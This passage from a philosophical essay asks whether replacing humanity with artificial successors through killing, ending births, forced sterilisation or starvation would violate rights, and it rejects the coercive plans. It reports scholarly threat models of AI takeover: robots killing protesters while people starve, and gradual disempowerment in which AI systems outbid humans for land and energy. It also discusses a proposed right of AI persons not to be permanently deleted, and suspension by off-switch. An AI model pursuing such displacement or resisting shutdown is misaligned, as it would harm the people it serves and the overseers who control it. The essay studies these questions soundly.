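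A successionist could answer that a universe without happy minds would be a catastrophe even if nobody was there to suffer from it. Many opponents of replacement similarly think human extinction would be terrible partly because so many future generations would never live. Threshold deontology does not by itself determine which catastrophes count. But on what the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the "sliding scale" version, lesser wrongs have lower thresholds, so it takes less to justify stepping on a snail than stepping on a baby. Forcing women to bear children is a lesser wrong than killing Anna, so if enough lives that would otherwise never begin could justify killing her, a smaller number should justify forced childbearing. Most people who worry about extinction would be appalled by that. They treat possible future lives as a reason to spend money and take precautions, but not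 to override anyone's rights over her own body.

The 80 could also present plan 1 as a way to prevent suffering. Knutsson finds killing to prevent worse things one of the least objectionable kinds of killing, as when a police officer shoots someone who is about to murder members of the public. Creating happier beings does not seem to him enough to justify killing. Humans cause a great deal of suffering, and he cites two experts who rated the lives of American farm animals on a scale from −10 to 10 and gave caged hens −8 and −7. A successionist who believed these ratings could say that humanity is a disaster for other animals and that plan 1 would end the disaster.

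That argument at least concerns beings who will otherwise suffer. But the 80 could close the cages without killing Anna, and to prevent future humans from suffering, they could try to persuade her not to have children. Killing everyone might not even reduce suffering. Knutsson notes that without humans there would be room for more wild animals, which would also suffer.

### When the successors already exist

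Suppose the 80 have already built a million successors who can think, feel and make plans. Erasing them would take away their futures, just as killing Anna would take away hers. They already exist, so saving them could count towards the threshold.

Heather Alexander and Jonathan Simon (2026), in *AI Rights with an Off-Switch*, consider what the law should do if such beings come to exist. They do not think current language models qualify as persons, and they do not advocate building systems that would. The criteria they discuss include the capacity to reason, act autonomously, remain the same individual over time, and have feelings or conscious experiences. They also want AI persons to be reliably moral and able to keep promises. Their working hypothesis is that such a person would have a fundamental right to "continuity of existence", which would protect it from permanent deletion. This right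 might also include a right to the energy the person needs, though they do not necessarily endorse that.

They distinguish a kill-switch, which destroys a system, from an off-switch, which suspends it and stores everything needed to restart it. In their view, suspension restricts an AI person's liberty without infringing its right to exist, as long as it does not become permanent. A government could therefore suspend a dangerous AI to protect human lives, much as it may quarantine a person with an infectious disease. A board of humans and AI persons would review the case, and a representative would speak for the suspended AI. The government would have to use the least restrictive means that would work.

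Alexander and Simon discuss AIs that endanger people. The 80 would have to reverse the argument to justify killing people who endanger nobody in order to help AIs. Alexander and Simon offer little support for that, since they say humans would keep an absolute right to have their states protect them from harm by AI under any proposal worth considering. They also doubt that proportionality would clearly permit deleting an AI that is merely predicted to kill people. If a court should hesitate to destroy an AI that might be deadly, it should hesitate much longer before letting anyone kill Anna, who is harmless.

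The least-restrictive-means rule would also settle many conflicts over resources in Anna's favour. Suppose the million successors need more electricity, and the only place for a new power station is the land where the 20 grow their food. The 80 could suspend some of the successors until they found another source of power. They could not suspend Anna, because, as Alexander and Simon point out, nobody knows how to put a human being "on ice" without an extreme risk of death or severe brain damage. Killing her would be unnecessary as long as the successors could wait, but the 80 would still have to look for more power, since a suspension that never ended would amount to deletion.

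The case is harder if the successors cannot wait. Suppose a fault is about to erase all million of them, backups included, and an engineer can stop it only by removing a component from Anna's pacemaker, which will kill her. The engineer faces Janik's choice, but with artificial beings in danger. If they are persons whose lives count as much as human lives, killing Anna would save 100 times as many lives as the threshold requires. A threshold deontologist who would let Janik kill the bystander would then have to let the engineer kill Anna. An absolutist would forbid both killings, and the German court's reasoning about the hijacked plane would not let the state order either. Anna would be entitled to the same protection as the plane's passengers, and AIs with equal rights would be entitled to no more than human beings in the same danger.

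Even if the engineer may kill Anna to rescue beings who already exist, that would not justify replacing humanity. It would not even justify killing the other 19 dissenters, whose deaths would save nobody, or killing Anna once he had found a spare part.

The 80 might try to create such an emergency. They could build a million successors knowing there was too little power and storage to keep them all, and then announce that the 20 must die to save them. They could also copy one successor a million times overnight, and it is unclear how many persons there would then be. The successors would have done nothing wrong, and if they were persons, they would have a serious claim to help. But that claim would be first against the 80 who made them. In the same way, a couple who have a child they cannot feed must give up their own comforts for it and may not kill a neighbour for his food.

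## Replacement by ending births, without killing anyone

The 80 could replace humanity without killing anyone if they were willing to wait. If none of the 100 had children, the last of them would die of old age within about 80 years, and only the successors would remain. In *Better Never to Have Been*, the South African philosopher David Benatar (2006) called this "dying-extinction", as opposed to "killing-extinction", in which a species ends because something kills its members. Plan 1 is killing-extinction, while plan 2, in which people choose to have no children, and plan 3, in which doctors sterilise everyone, both aim at dying-extinction.

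Benatar, who is not a successionist, thinks that coming into existence is always a serious harm. Mogensen, in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival*, quotes his view that it would be better if there were "no more people (and indeed no more conscious life)", which would exclude conscious machines too. But Benatar also thinks death is usually bad for people, because it deprives them of the good things still to come in their lives and because it annihilates them. Leak (2026), in *Better Never to Have Been, Better to Cease to Be?*, examines whether these two reasons stop Benatar's view from implying that people would be better off dead. The reasons also explain why his distinction between not creating people and killing them matters to those who do not share his pessimism. Killing Anna would deprive her of decades of life and annihilate her, whereas a child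 who is never conceived has no future to lose.

### Why nobody has a right to be conceived

Feinberg (1974), in *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations*, argued that the beings that can have rights are those that have interests or can come to have them. People may have a duty to keep the Taj Mahal in good repair, but they do not owe that duty to the building, because nothing is good or bad for a building. The people of 500 years from now will need fertile soil and fresh air, whoever they turn out to be. Feinberg compares them to shadowy human figures in the distance, at whom nobody may throw bombs merely because he cannot tell who they are or how many there are.

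These rights depend on the future people coming into existence. The law can hold property for an unborn child on the same condition, and cancels the arrangement if the child dies before birth. The child's future interests are a reason to protect the property now, but they do not give the child an interest in being born. Feinberg could think of no other basis for a right to come into existence, but he allowed that there might be one.

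Feinberg tested this view on an extreme case. Suppose that everyone alive voluntarily agrees never to have children again, perhaps because the whole world has converted to a religion that requires sexual abstinence. The species would end within decades. Feinberg was inclined to call this "deplorable, lamentable, and a deeply moving tragedy", but he thought it would violate nobody's rights, because there would be no future generation to complain that anyone had damaged its interests.

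Everyone in this example agrees, whereas 20 of the 100 disagree. But the example doesn't depend on unanimity, because each person in it decides only whether to have children herself, and she could rightly make the same decision even if everyone else disagreed. In Hohfeld's terms, each of the 80 has a privilege not to have children, because she owes nobody a duty to have them. The 80 therefore don't need a vote to carry out their part of plan 2, and holding one gives them no authority over the 20.

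### Shiller's argument for stepping aside

Shiller's *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* argues that it would be good to bring about human extinction by ending births, without killing anyone, if artificial beings took humanity's place. The argument has five steps.

1. People will be able to build artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every morally relevant way. These minds could fall in love, feel joy and write novels.
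2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out human defects, such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nobody can fulfil.
3. When people can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should do so, even if this changes who will exist. Shiller calls this the Future Beneficence Principle.
4. Land, energy and raw materials are finite, and they would produce more well-being if people spent them on artificial beings than on human children.
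5. Once such beings are possible, humans should therefore engineer their own extinction and leave their resources to them.

The argument depends mostly on its third step. Shiller supports this step with a more widely accepted principle, that nobody should gain a little by making future generations much worse off. A generation that heats the planet for profit is not excused by the fact that different people would have been born in a cooler world, and that its victims would therefore never have existed without the pollution. But a choice that determines who will exist does not make any particular person worse off than she would otherwise have been. Shiller infers that the wrong must lie in choosing a future with less well-being over one with more. It is then hard to see why people should avoid the worse future but have no reason to bring about a better one.

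On Feinberg's account, the difference might be that the people who inherit a polluted world will exist and have lungs that the pollution damages, even if they would never have lived without it. If nobody builds the successors, no successor will have interests that anyone has damaged. Someone can therefore condemn the polluters for violating rights without accepting that anyone has a right to be created. This does not refute Shiller, who claims only that there is a strong moral reason to create happier beings.

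Shiller writes that his conclusion does not justify "forcibly bringing about such a change against the wishes of currently existing people". He does not want anyone to commit suicide either. He would let humanity end by generational replacement, or die out gradually as each generation had fewer children than the last. He also says that no one should be barred from having natural children, and that a right to reproductive autonomy may leave the final decision to each person. He calls replacement the "good and decent thing" for the species to do, but does not commit to the claim that refusing would be wrong.

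These limits make the argument safe for Anna, but they mean that humanity might not end. If she and a few others keep having children, the 80 have no permitted way to complete the replacement. Shiller comes close to accepting this in his discussion of diversity, where he says his proposal could allow small communities with a "token number" of humans. But if the members of such a community have a right to have children, it may not stay that small.

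Another difficulty with his third step is that he compares the gain to future generations with the loss "to ourselves", and that loss may be very uneven. A man who never wanted children and admires machines loses almost nothing under plan 2, while Anna may lose much of what she hoped would outlast her.

### What the last generation would lose

Shiller accepts that the last humans must be able to live in relative comfort. He sees no reason why they must feel despair or loneliness, because they would have one another and their artificial progeny for company. The philosopher Samuel Scheffler gives a reason to worry. In his 2012 lectures, *The Afterlife*, he argues that much of what people do depends on their confidence that others will go on living after they die, which is what he means by "afterlife".

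One of Scheffler's examples comes from P. D. James's 1992 novel *The Children of Men*, in which nobody has had a baby for more than 25 years. Nobody has to die early, yet the characters lose interest in almost everything, even sex. The government opens "national porn shops" to try to revive their interest in it. Scheffler finds it plausible that a real infertile world would be full of apathy and despair, and that its institutions would decay.

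Some activities would lose their point directly. Cancer researchers work towards treatments that may be decades away, and many artists hope for an audience after their death. People who practise a religion want to pass it on, and others work for the future of a nation or community. Scheffler suspects that people would also enjoy music, food and nature less, though he expects this to vary more from person to person. He admits that this is all speculation, and that a novelist has no special authority on how people would behave.

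James's world also differs from plan 2 because nobody in it inherits anything. The 80 expect successors to read their books and continue their research, so they might die content. Anna does not regard the successors as her heirs, but under plan 2 she can have children and teach them whatever she wants to preserve. If the 20 want children and can have them, they do not live in an infertile world. Plan 3 would force them into one, and those who had voted against it would suffer most.

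In *What's wrong with human extinction?*, Finneron-Burns (2017) examines four reasons extinction could be wrong. It would prevent millions of people from being born, it would end rational life and civilisation, it could cause existing people pain or early death, and it could traumatise them psychologically.

She assesses these reasons using T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, the theory that an act is wrong if it violates principles that nobody could reasonably reject. Under this theory, only individuals can object to a principle, and only because of how it would affect them. People's complaints cannot be added together, and nobody can object merely because the world would contain less of something valuable.

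Finneron-Burns therefore rejects the first two reasons. Nobody bears the burden of not having been born, and the loss of civilisation is not, as such, a burden on any particular person. The other two reasons count, since pain, early death and trauma all happen to somebody. Almost every way for humanity to end would involve at least one of these harms, so few would be permissible on this view. A war kills people, and sudden infertility would distress many who had wanted a family. An extinction that everyone freely chose would be the most likely exception.

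Anna's distress under plan 2 counts as a reason of the fourth kind. But to forbid the plan, she would have to defend a principle that requires other people to have children for her peace of mind. A woman who had to go through a pregnancy and raise a child against her will could reasonably reject that principle, because her burden would be heavier than Anna's. This would be true even if 20 people felt the same distress as Anna, because contractualism does not let them combine their complaints.

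The right to life does not protect people from this distress either. When Marie Smith Jones died in Alaska in 2008, she was the last native speaker of Eyak. None of her children had learned it, because they grew up when people thought it wrong to speak anything but English. She had lost something that gives many lives their meaning, and the pressure on the language was unjust. But the neighbours who raised their children in English did not violate her right to life.

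### The claims of people who never exist

Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, think that Finneron-Burns dismisses her first reason too quickly. They say her argument considers only people's interest in avoiding burdens, but people also have an interest in receiving benefits. Drawing on late work by Derek Parfit, they argue that coming into existence can be good for someone without being better for her than never existing. A person who never exists has no level of well-being, not even zero, so her life can't be compared with never existing. But if she exists and has a good life, that life is good for her.

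When people choose whether to have a child, only having the child leads to an outcome that will be good for somebody, since the child would be glad to be alive. Beard and Kaczmarek think this could give people a reason on the child's behalf to reject a principle that would prevent her from existing.

They support this with the case of a child whose life would be nothing but misery. Nearly everyone agrees that it is wrong to create her, although before she is created nobody exists who has an interest in avoiding that life. If a bad life can count against creating someone, they see no reason in principle why a good life could not count in favour. Many philosophers accept the first claim but deny the second, a view called the procreation asymmetry. Roberts (2025) argues in *Can We Explain the Extinction Intuition* that two of Jeff McMahan's main arguments against the asymmetry fall short.

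Finneron-Burns worries that if merely possible people had claims, almost every act would wrong somebody, because even small choices affect who will later be born. Beard and Kaczmarek reply that these claims may weigh less than those of existing people. Someone who already exists can be worse off than she would otherwise have been, and her claim to avoid this could take priority over a possible person's claim to be created. They concede that a contractualist may still hold that possible people have no claims, but they deny that contractualism requires this view.

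If they are right, ending births is worse than Feinberg thought, but replacement may not be. The successors are also possible people, or at least possible beings with good lives. If Anna's unborn great-grandchildren have a claim to be created, so do the successors. Their claims might even be stronger if Shiller is right that they would be happier and need fewer resources. So an argument against extinction that appeals to the interests of those who would never live gives Anna little help against someone who wants to create different beings instead.

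The right to life, in the sense relevant here, protects people from being killed. It doesn't include a claim to be created, which would require someone to provide their body and usually years of care. If it did, couples who use contraception would routinely violate it.

### Whether extinction would wrong the dead

A unanimous decision to end births might still wrong people who died long ago. Kaczmarek and Beard argue in *Human Extinction and Our Obligations to the Past* that earlier generations sacrificed "life, limb and livelihood" for posterity, and that human extinction would make their sacrifices less worthwhile. In their main example, Michael gives part of his liver to Jeff, a stranger, and shortens his own life by ten years. Jeff then drinks heavily and dies of cirrhosis four months later. Jeff seems to have wronged Michael, even if he never promised to stay sober.

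Finneron-Burns (2021), in *Human Extinction and Moral Worthwhileness*, replied that it is unclear what it takes to realise the benefits of a sacrifice. She also thought the argument assumed, without support, that existence can benefit people. In one of her examples, someone gives the neighbours a million dollars, hoping they will set up a college fund for their children, but they spend it on a new kitchen. She thinks they betray no trust, because they never agreed to anything.

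Kaczmarek and Beard, in *Do We Owe the Past a Future?*, answer that the neighbours do betray a trust but may have a good excuse, since giving up the kitchen might be too much to ask of them. A sacrifice gives its beneficiaries reasons to make it worthwhile, and how much these reasons require depends partly on how much the beneficiaries would have to give up. Kaczmarek and Beard defend the idea that existence can be a benefit by pointing to people's gratitude towards those who prevented a nuclear war, such as the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov. Many people alive today would never have been born after such a war, so they cannot say that it would have left them worse off, yet their gratitude does not seem mistaken.

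The example of Michael and Jeff is persuasive, but it doesn't by itself establish a duty to have children. Kaczmarek and Beard accept that nobody has to make a greater sacrifice than her benefactor made, and that a decisive obligation to the past should broadly fit people's own idea of a good life. By those standards, a woman who wants no children can hardly owe it to the soldiers and reformers of earlier centuries to have one.

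The argument is also weaker against replacement than against extinction with no successors. Kaczmarek and Beard say that people who leave unfinished business to others should expect them to respond to moral reasons, not only to their benefactors' wishes. If the successors' lives were as good as the 80 believe, then leaving them everything that earlier generations built might make those generations' sacrifices more worthwhile. The dead's expectation of human heirs would not matter by itself. Anna could answer that some of what her ancestors valued, such as family life and a shared history, would end with humanity. Whether it would end depends on what the successors are like, and on whether they would continue that history or only store it.

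People who are already dead cannot be killed, so if plan 2 wrongs them, it does so by wasting what they gave. A living person who doesn't want children would have to weigh that wrong against her own freedom.

### Life with dignity and future generations

Anna might look for a broader right to life in the UN Human Rights Committee's General Comment No. 36. In paragraph 3, the Committee says people are entitled "to enjoy a life with dignity". She could argue that nobody can live with dignity among the last humans, with every school closed and no one to carry on her work.

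But the Committee uses the phrase for the conditions in which people live. It asks states to deal with hunger, homelessness, disease and pollution. In 2019 it found that Paraguay had violated the right to life by failing to control pesticides that had poisoned a farming community, where one man died. Later that year it ruled against Ioane Teitiota, who had sought asylum in New Zealand because of rising seas in Kiribati. But it added that life in a disappearing country might become incompatible with dignity before the country was submerged.

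The final decades of a dying-extinction could raise a similar problem. Benatar himself called the prospect bleak because no younger generation would be there to grow crops or run hospitals (quoted in Quillette's *The Anti-Natalist Paradox*, 2018). Anna may well have a claim to food and nursing when she is old, but that does not oblige the 80 to have children who would provide them, particularly if the 80 can build machines to do the work.

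Paragraph 62 seems more promising, because it describes environmental damage as a threat to the ability of "present and future generations" to enjoy the right to life. But it is better read as protecting Feinberg's contingent rights than as forbidding a successionist to prevent future generations from existing. States must not leave a poisoned planet to the people who will live later, but nobody has to ensure that there are such people. Elsewhere in the same document, the Committee asks states to give people access to a wide range of affordable contraceptives, which it could hardly do if it thought people had a right to be conceived.

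### What the 20 can demand if births end by choice

Under plan 2, then, the 80 who stay childless do not violate Anna's right to life. But she does have a right that they not stop her and her friends from having children. Article 23 of the Covenant recognises the right of men and women "to marry and to found a family". Neither right entitles anyone to a partner. If the only man Anna wants a child with is one of the 80, he may refuse, even if she or the species needs him.

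This freedom could make a large difference. Suppose the 20 form ten couples, and each couple in every generation has three children. They will have 30 children and about 100 great-great-grandchildren. Twenty people are a small and risky founding population, and inbreeding could cause illness, but some communities have begun with only a few more. In 1790, 27 people settled on Pitcairn Island in the South Pacific. Nine were mutineers from HMS *Bounty*, and most of the rest were Tahitians. By 1856 nearly 200 people lived there, although only a few outsiders had joined them.

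Ben changed his mind about dying under plan 1, and he could also change his mind about having children. If he had promised the other 79 not to have any, they might be disappointed in him, but they could not operate on him to make him keep his word. Any child he had would be a person with the same right to life as everyone else. The 80 could not treat the child as a mistake in the plan, even though they had never agreed to its birth.

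Feinberg's contingent rights would also protect the children of the 20 before they were born. A plan for humanity to end with the present generation would not entitle the 80 to bury leaking waste under the valley where the 20 live. Once children are likely to grow up there, the 80 have to consider them just as they would anyone else's descendants.

The example leaves out a problem that a real voluntary plan would have, which is that some children would already be alive when the adults decided. A girl who is three when births stop may be among the last people on Earth, and she will have had no say in it. Most of the adults who decided would be dead by the time she was old. This is a reason to end births slowly, if at all, and to provide for her. But she has no more right than Anna does to have other people give her younger companions.

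### Why compulsory sterilisation is wrong even though nobody dies

Plan 3 prevents the 20 from keeping humanity going. The forced operation does not violate Anna's right not to be killed, since it neither kills her nor shortens her life, but it does violate other rights that she has at least as much reason to insist on.

In *V.C. v. Slovakia* (2011), the European Court of Human Rights found that a forced sterilisation had violated the ban on inhuman and degrading treatment and the woman's right to private and family life. Doctors at a public hospital in Slovakia had sterilised the woman, who was Roma, during a caesarean section in 2000. While she was in labour, they told her that another pregnancy could kill her or the baby and asked her to sign a request she did not understand. Her case did not depend on the right to life, because she had survived.

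In Peru in 1998, health workers pressured María Mamérita Mestanza into a sterilisation during a government campaign, and she died of complications days later. In a 2003 settlement with her family, Peru accepted that it had violated her rights to life and to humane treatment. If the operations in plan 3 killed some of the patients, the 80 would be responsible for those deaths too.

Anna could appeal to Article 17 of the Covenant, which protects her from arbitrary or unlawful interference with her privacy and family, and to Article 23, which protects her right to found a family. But a government can suspend both in an emergency, and the 80 might argue that an interference is not arbitrary if a fair vote has approved it. Article 7, by contrast, forbids torture and cruel, inhuman or degrading treatment even in an emergency, and it has no exception for treatment that the law authorises, so the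 80 could not rely on their vote. The UN Human Rights Committee asks states to report under this article on how they prevent forced sterilisation. In one respect Article 7 protects Anna better than Article 6, which allows some killings, such as those in self-defence.

Majorities have approved forced sterilisation before. Virginia's legislature passed a sterilisation law in 1924, and the US Supreme Court upheld it three years later, by eight votes to one, in the case of Carrie Buck, whom the state had classed as feeble-minded. American states sterilised more than 60,000 people under such laws. Elected legislatures and courts therefore cannot be relied on to prevent forced sterilisation, and few people would now say that the votes made it acceptable.

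The natural rights argument applies here too, even if sterilisation is not a kind of killing. Locke writes in section 27 that every man has "a property in his own person", and Nozick thought that people own themselves. If Anna never gave the 80 authority over her body, they have no authority to end her life or to cut her fallopian tubes. The German court's objection to treating people as mere objects also applies, because the doctors would alter her body to serve the 80's plans for the future.

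Some lawyers would still treat all this as part of the right to life. Article 21 of India's constitution protects "life or personal liberty", and India's Supreme Court has interpreted it to include reproductive rights. It did so in a 2016 case about sterilisation camps, including one in Bihar where a surgeon had operated on 53 women in about two hours. If the right to life means the right to live as one chooses, plan 3 clearly violates it. But governments restrict how people live in many legitimate ways. A right that covers all of those choices cannot be as firm as a right not to be killed, so Anna has a stronger argument if she relies on a separate right over her own body.

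The 80 could try to end births without surgery. If they put a contraceptive in the water supply, nobody would have to hold Anna down, but they would still be drugging her to keep her from having a child she wanted. If they fined parents for each birth, they would leave her body alone but still punish her for founding a family. If they offered money to people who stayed childless, she could turn it down, so the offer would be consistent with plan 2 as long as she did not need the money to live.

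They could also present sterilisation as a compromise, since it is less bad than killing. On the sliding-scale version of threshold deontology, a lesser wrong takes less to justify. If the 80 had to sterilise a few people to stop a disease that would otherwise kill millions, some threshold deontologists would let them. But plan 3, like plan 1, rescues nobody. The 80 can stay childless and build their successors whatever Anna does, so they would gain only the space and energy that the children of the 20 would have used.

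## Plans whose status as killing is disputed

The 80 may not want to wait for the 20 to die of old age. In plan 4, they free the land sooner by turning the farms and drug factories over to the successors, and Anna starves or dies of an infection. The 80 can say that hunger or bacteria killed her. In plan 5, they destroy her brain while scanning it and say that she is alive in the computer.

Three questions help to decide such cases. The first is whether somebody started the process that killed Anna, kept it going, or only failed to stop it. The second is whether she already had a claim to what the others took or withheld. The third is whether anyone could have foreseen that she would die.

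Foreseeing a death does not by itself make someone a killer. A man who buys a car instead of giving the money to famine relief can foresee that someone he might have saved will die, but few people would call him a murderer. Foresight still matters, because someone who foresaw a death cannot claim ignorance. It matters more for a state, since the UN Human Rights Committee counts some foreseeable deaths as deprivation of life even when the state only failed to act.

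### Taking food away and no longer sharing it

In *A Defense of Abortion* (1971), the American philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson argued that a right to life is not a right to everything a person needs to live. She wrote that if she were dying and only the touch of Henry Fonda's hand on her forehead could save her, it would be kind of him to fly in from the West Coast, but she would have no right to his help. Nozick agreed that what one person needs may belong to someone else.

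The 80 therefore do not violate Anna's right to life merely by keeping something she will die without, as long as it is theirs to keep. Thomson imagines a boy who eats a whole box of chocolates in front of his little brother. He is greedy but not unjust if the box was a present to him alone, but if it was a present to both boys, he has taken what belonged to his brother.

McMahan's *Killing, letting die, and withdrawing aid* (1993) examines people who remove aid or protection keeping someone alive. In his best-known example, a man jumps from a burning building towards a net that a firefighter has put there. An enemy who snatches the net away kills the man, but if the firefighter moves it to catch two other people, he only lets the man die. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, McMahan's rule is that removing a barrier to harm is killing, rather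 than letting die, unless the remover provided the barrier and the barrier either needs his continuing effort or has not yet begun to work.

This rule separates several versions of plan 4. If the 80 seize fields that belong to the 20, they are like the enemy with the net, and they kill whoever starves. If they grow the food themselves and stop sending it, then under the rule they let the 20 die, like the man in another of McMahan's cases who phones his accountant to stop a payment that would have saved distant villagers. But suppose the 80 once built a dam above the valley where the 20 live, and it works without anything more from them. If they now pull it down for its steel, they kill the people in the valley, even though the dam was theirs.

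Philosophers disagree about how to classify such cases. Warren Quinn and Jonathan Bennett would count every active removal of a barrier as doing harm, while Samuel Rickless would count nearly all of them as allowing harm. Timothy Hall puts them in a third category, denials of resources, whose morality depends largely on who has a right to the resource. If the fields are Anna's, the 80 have violated her rights on nearly any of these accounts, whether or not their act is called killing.

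Even someone who withdraws his own property may do something terrible. In Woollard (2012), *The Doctrine of Doing and Allowing I*, a private citizen moves his own net away from a falling man to save his wife, who is trapped in another burning building. Woollard thinks this is permissible, although he could not take a net that belonged to the falling man. But if he moved his own net only to protect its expensive frame from the heat, many people would call it murder. Woollard still classifies this as allowing harm, and thinks it seems worse because the man had to act. The 80 are more like the man protecting the frame, because they stop the deliveries to make room for beings who do not yet exist, and no one's life depends on the new power station.

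The 80 may also have given Anna a claim to food that they grow. Suppose they promised ten years ago to feed everyone from automated farms, and the 20 gave up farming and let their tools rust because of that promise. Stopping the deliveries now would break a promise that the 20 depend on to survive. The 80 would at least have to keep sending food until the 20 could grow their own again.

All this assumes that killing is worse than letting die. Rachels argues in *Killing and Starving to Death* that letting someone die is just as bad, including when people in rich countries could give to famine relief and do not. On his view, if the 80 could easily feed Anna, letting her starve would be as bad as shooting her, whoever owned the fields.

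Anna should hesitate before relying on the view that killing is no worse than letting die. If that view is right, it is hard to see why anyone should refuse to kill one person to save two. McMahan himself, considering that choice, found it hard to believe that how someone acts on a single occasion could matter more than a whole human life. The view gives Anna a stronger claim to food, but it also gives her less protection against people who would kill her to save others.

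Quinn defended the distinction by arguing that if others may kill a person whenever they stand to gain more than he loses, his body seems to belong to the human community rather than to him. Frances Howard-Snyder replied that the same argument could support other ways of ranking rights, however arbitrary. But Quinn's argument does explain why Anna might want a firm right not to be killed more than an equally firm right to be fed, since she can often get food in some other way but cannot get another body.

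### Who owns the land

If the 80 own the farms, a lot depends on how much land they may own. Locke thought people could acquire land by working it, provided they left "enough, and as good" for others, a condition philosophers call the Lockean proviso. For example, a man who drinks from a river injures nobody, because a whole river remains.

Nozick's version of the Lockean proviso forbids people from taking ownership of something if doing so leaves others worse off than if it had stayed in common use. So nobody may take over the only water hole in a desert and charge what he likes. The same limit applies to a man who acquired one of many water holes if the others later dry up, even if he did not cause it. The owner of an island also may not order a shipwrecked sailor back into the sea for trespassing.

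With only 100 people on Earth, the proviso is easy to satisfy. The successors could have Europe and Asia while the 20 farmed in Africa. But once the successors hold all the land that could feed Anna, the 80 have violated the proviso, even if they acquired each field honestly. When they fence her out, they keep her from land she has a right to use, so her death is much closer to a killing than to a refusal of charity.

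Medicine is a harder case for her. Nozick describes a researcher who makes a new drug from materials that anyone could obtain and sells it only on his own terms. He does not violate the proviso, because the sick are no worse off than if he had never invented the drug. The 80 could say the same about the antibiotics that would have cured Anna's infection, except that they did not invent them. Alexander Fleming discovered penicillin in 1928, and all 100 people equally inherited the knowledge of how to make it. The 80 may perhaps stop making drugs for other people, but they may not burn the manuals or, if all 100 inherited the only factory, take it over.

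Locke was more generous than Nozick. In section 42 of the *First Treatise of Government*, he says that a person with no other means of subsistence has a title to part of other people's surplus. He writes that God has not left anyone so much at another's mercy "that he may starve him if he please". Anna would then have a claim to food that the 80 had grown, as long as they had more than they needed. They might reply that they have no surplus because the successors need the energy. But until someone builds the successors, the 80 still have a surplus, which they would like to use for the successors.

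### What human rights law says about hunger

Paragraph 26 of General Comment No. 36 applies the right to life to the general conditions in which people live. It calls for states to ensure, where necessary, that people get access "without delay" to essential goods and services such as food, water, shelter, health care, electricity and sanitation. This access does not depend on whether a person owns anything.

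The same paragraph lists the deprivation of indigenous peoples' land and resources among the conditions that may threaten life. The Blackfeet of Montana, for example, depended on government rations after hunters had destroyed the bison herds. The rations were far too small, and several hundred Blackfeet starved in the winter of 1883–84. A government that takes over the land people live from and then fails to feed them is responsible for their deaths, even if it does not shoot them.

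The UN Human Rights Committee does not treat every death from poverty as a violation of the right to life. It asks states for "appropriate measures", and elsewhere it says that protecting people from private threats must not impose a disproportionate burden on the state. But in 2018 it found that Canada had violated the rights of Nell Toussaint, a migrant without legal status, including her right to life, by excluding her from publicly funded health care when she was dangerously ill. Canada disagreed with the finding. The 80 would have a weaker defence than Canada, because Canada could point to the cost of treating everyone who was in the country illegally, while the 80 would be shutting down farms and factories that already worked.

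Plan 4 could also be a crime. The Rome Statute's definition of extermination includes depriving people of food and medicine when this is "calculated to bring about the destruction of part of a population". Under the statute, a person intends a consequence if he knows that it will occur in the ordinary course of events. If the 80 know that people left without food will starve, they intend those deaths, even if they only want the land and regret the deaths.

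### Starvation that nobody plans

Anna could lose her food without anyone adopting plan 4. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) that economies and governments serve people fairly well today partly because firms need workers and customers, and states need taxpayers and soldiers. If AI systems do most of this work better and more cheaply, firms that insist on human staff will lose to competitors that don't, and states funded by taxes on AI profits will have less reason to care what their citizens want.

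Kulveit and colleagues distinguish two outcomes, neither of which requires AI to scheme or seize power. In relative disempowerment, people may be richer than ever but have little influence over what happens. In absolute disempowerment, they struggle to meet even basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy. Food may be too expensive for them even while entertainment is almost free. AI systems outbid them for land, energy and raw materials, and markets stop maintaining supply chains that only people need.

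Only absolute disempowerment threatens the right to life. If Anna has a comfortable income and no say in anything, she may have lost something important, but nobody is killing or starving her.

In a story in Critch and Tsimerman (2025), *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*, robots gain legal rights, take over most work and come to outnumber human voters. Farming stops in more and more regions because solar panels bring in more money than crops. Robots kill some of the people who protest violently, and most other people starve. Critch and Tsimerman call this "unintentional omnicide". They leave out extinction through falling birth rates because they are writing about futures in which most or all people are killed. They therefore count starvation as killing even when nobody intended it.

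That is a broad use of the word "kill". Suppose 10,000 firms each buy one field at the market price, and the last purchase leaves too little farmland to feed the 20. No single firm caused the famine, since the other 9,999 purchases would have produced almost the same shortage. It sounds odd to say that a firm killed Anna by buying a field from a willing seller she never met.

Nozick's theory nevertheless limits what these firms may do. He held that the proviso still applies after property changes hands, so nobody may add a piece of property to a collection that leaves others worse off than the baseline. He applied this to owners acting independently as well as to those acting together. Anna might then have a right to farm some of the land even though nobody stole it from her.

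Famines have happened in much this way. The economist Amartya Sen estimated that Bengal had more food in 1943 than in 1941, when there was no famine, though some historians dispute his harvest figures. Wartime spending pushed up the price of rice much faster than the wages of farm labourers, and between two and three million people died. Sen wrote in *Poverty and Famines* (1981) that starvation can reflect "legality with a vengeance", because the law protected the owners of food from people who had no money to buy it. A government could still have prevented many of the deaths, and people asking who was responsible will look to the government before any particular grain merchant.

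The same is true of gradual disempowerment. States must protect life against reasonably foreseeable threats from private companies, and a government would struggle to call this threat unforeseeable after so many published warnings. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) classifies gradual loss of control as unintentional and caused by many agents at once. It concludes that much of the prevention would happen late in the process, through managing how society adopts AI and making sure that people's needs are met.

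A monthly payment from the state may not be enough. Kulveit and colleagues warn that redistribution moves the problem from the economy to the government, because people who live on payments have no leverage over the state that pays them. Anna would be safer if the 20 owned farmland, a power supply and the machines to run both, and if the law barred anyone from buying them out.

These scenarios could be wrong. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), which criticises two of them, points out that such accounts assume technological progress will continue uninterrupted while people lose power. People who are going hungry might well interrupt that progress, at least while data centres still need human electricians.

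If the 80 wanted replacement, however, they could help the process along. Suppose a law reserves enough farmland to feed everyone, and the 80 repeal it so that the successors' companies can bid for the land. On McMahan's rule, the 80 cannot claim to be withdrawing only their own aid, even if they say they merely stopped interfering with the market. The whole community made the law, including Anna, who has been living under its protection. The comparison with the dam is imperfect, since a law needs courts and police to maintain it, but the 80 know what the repeal will do and want that result.

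### Keeping the last generation alive

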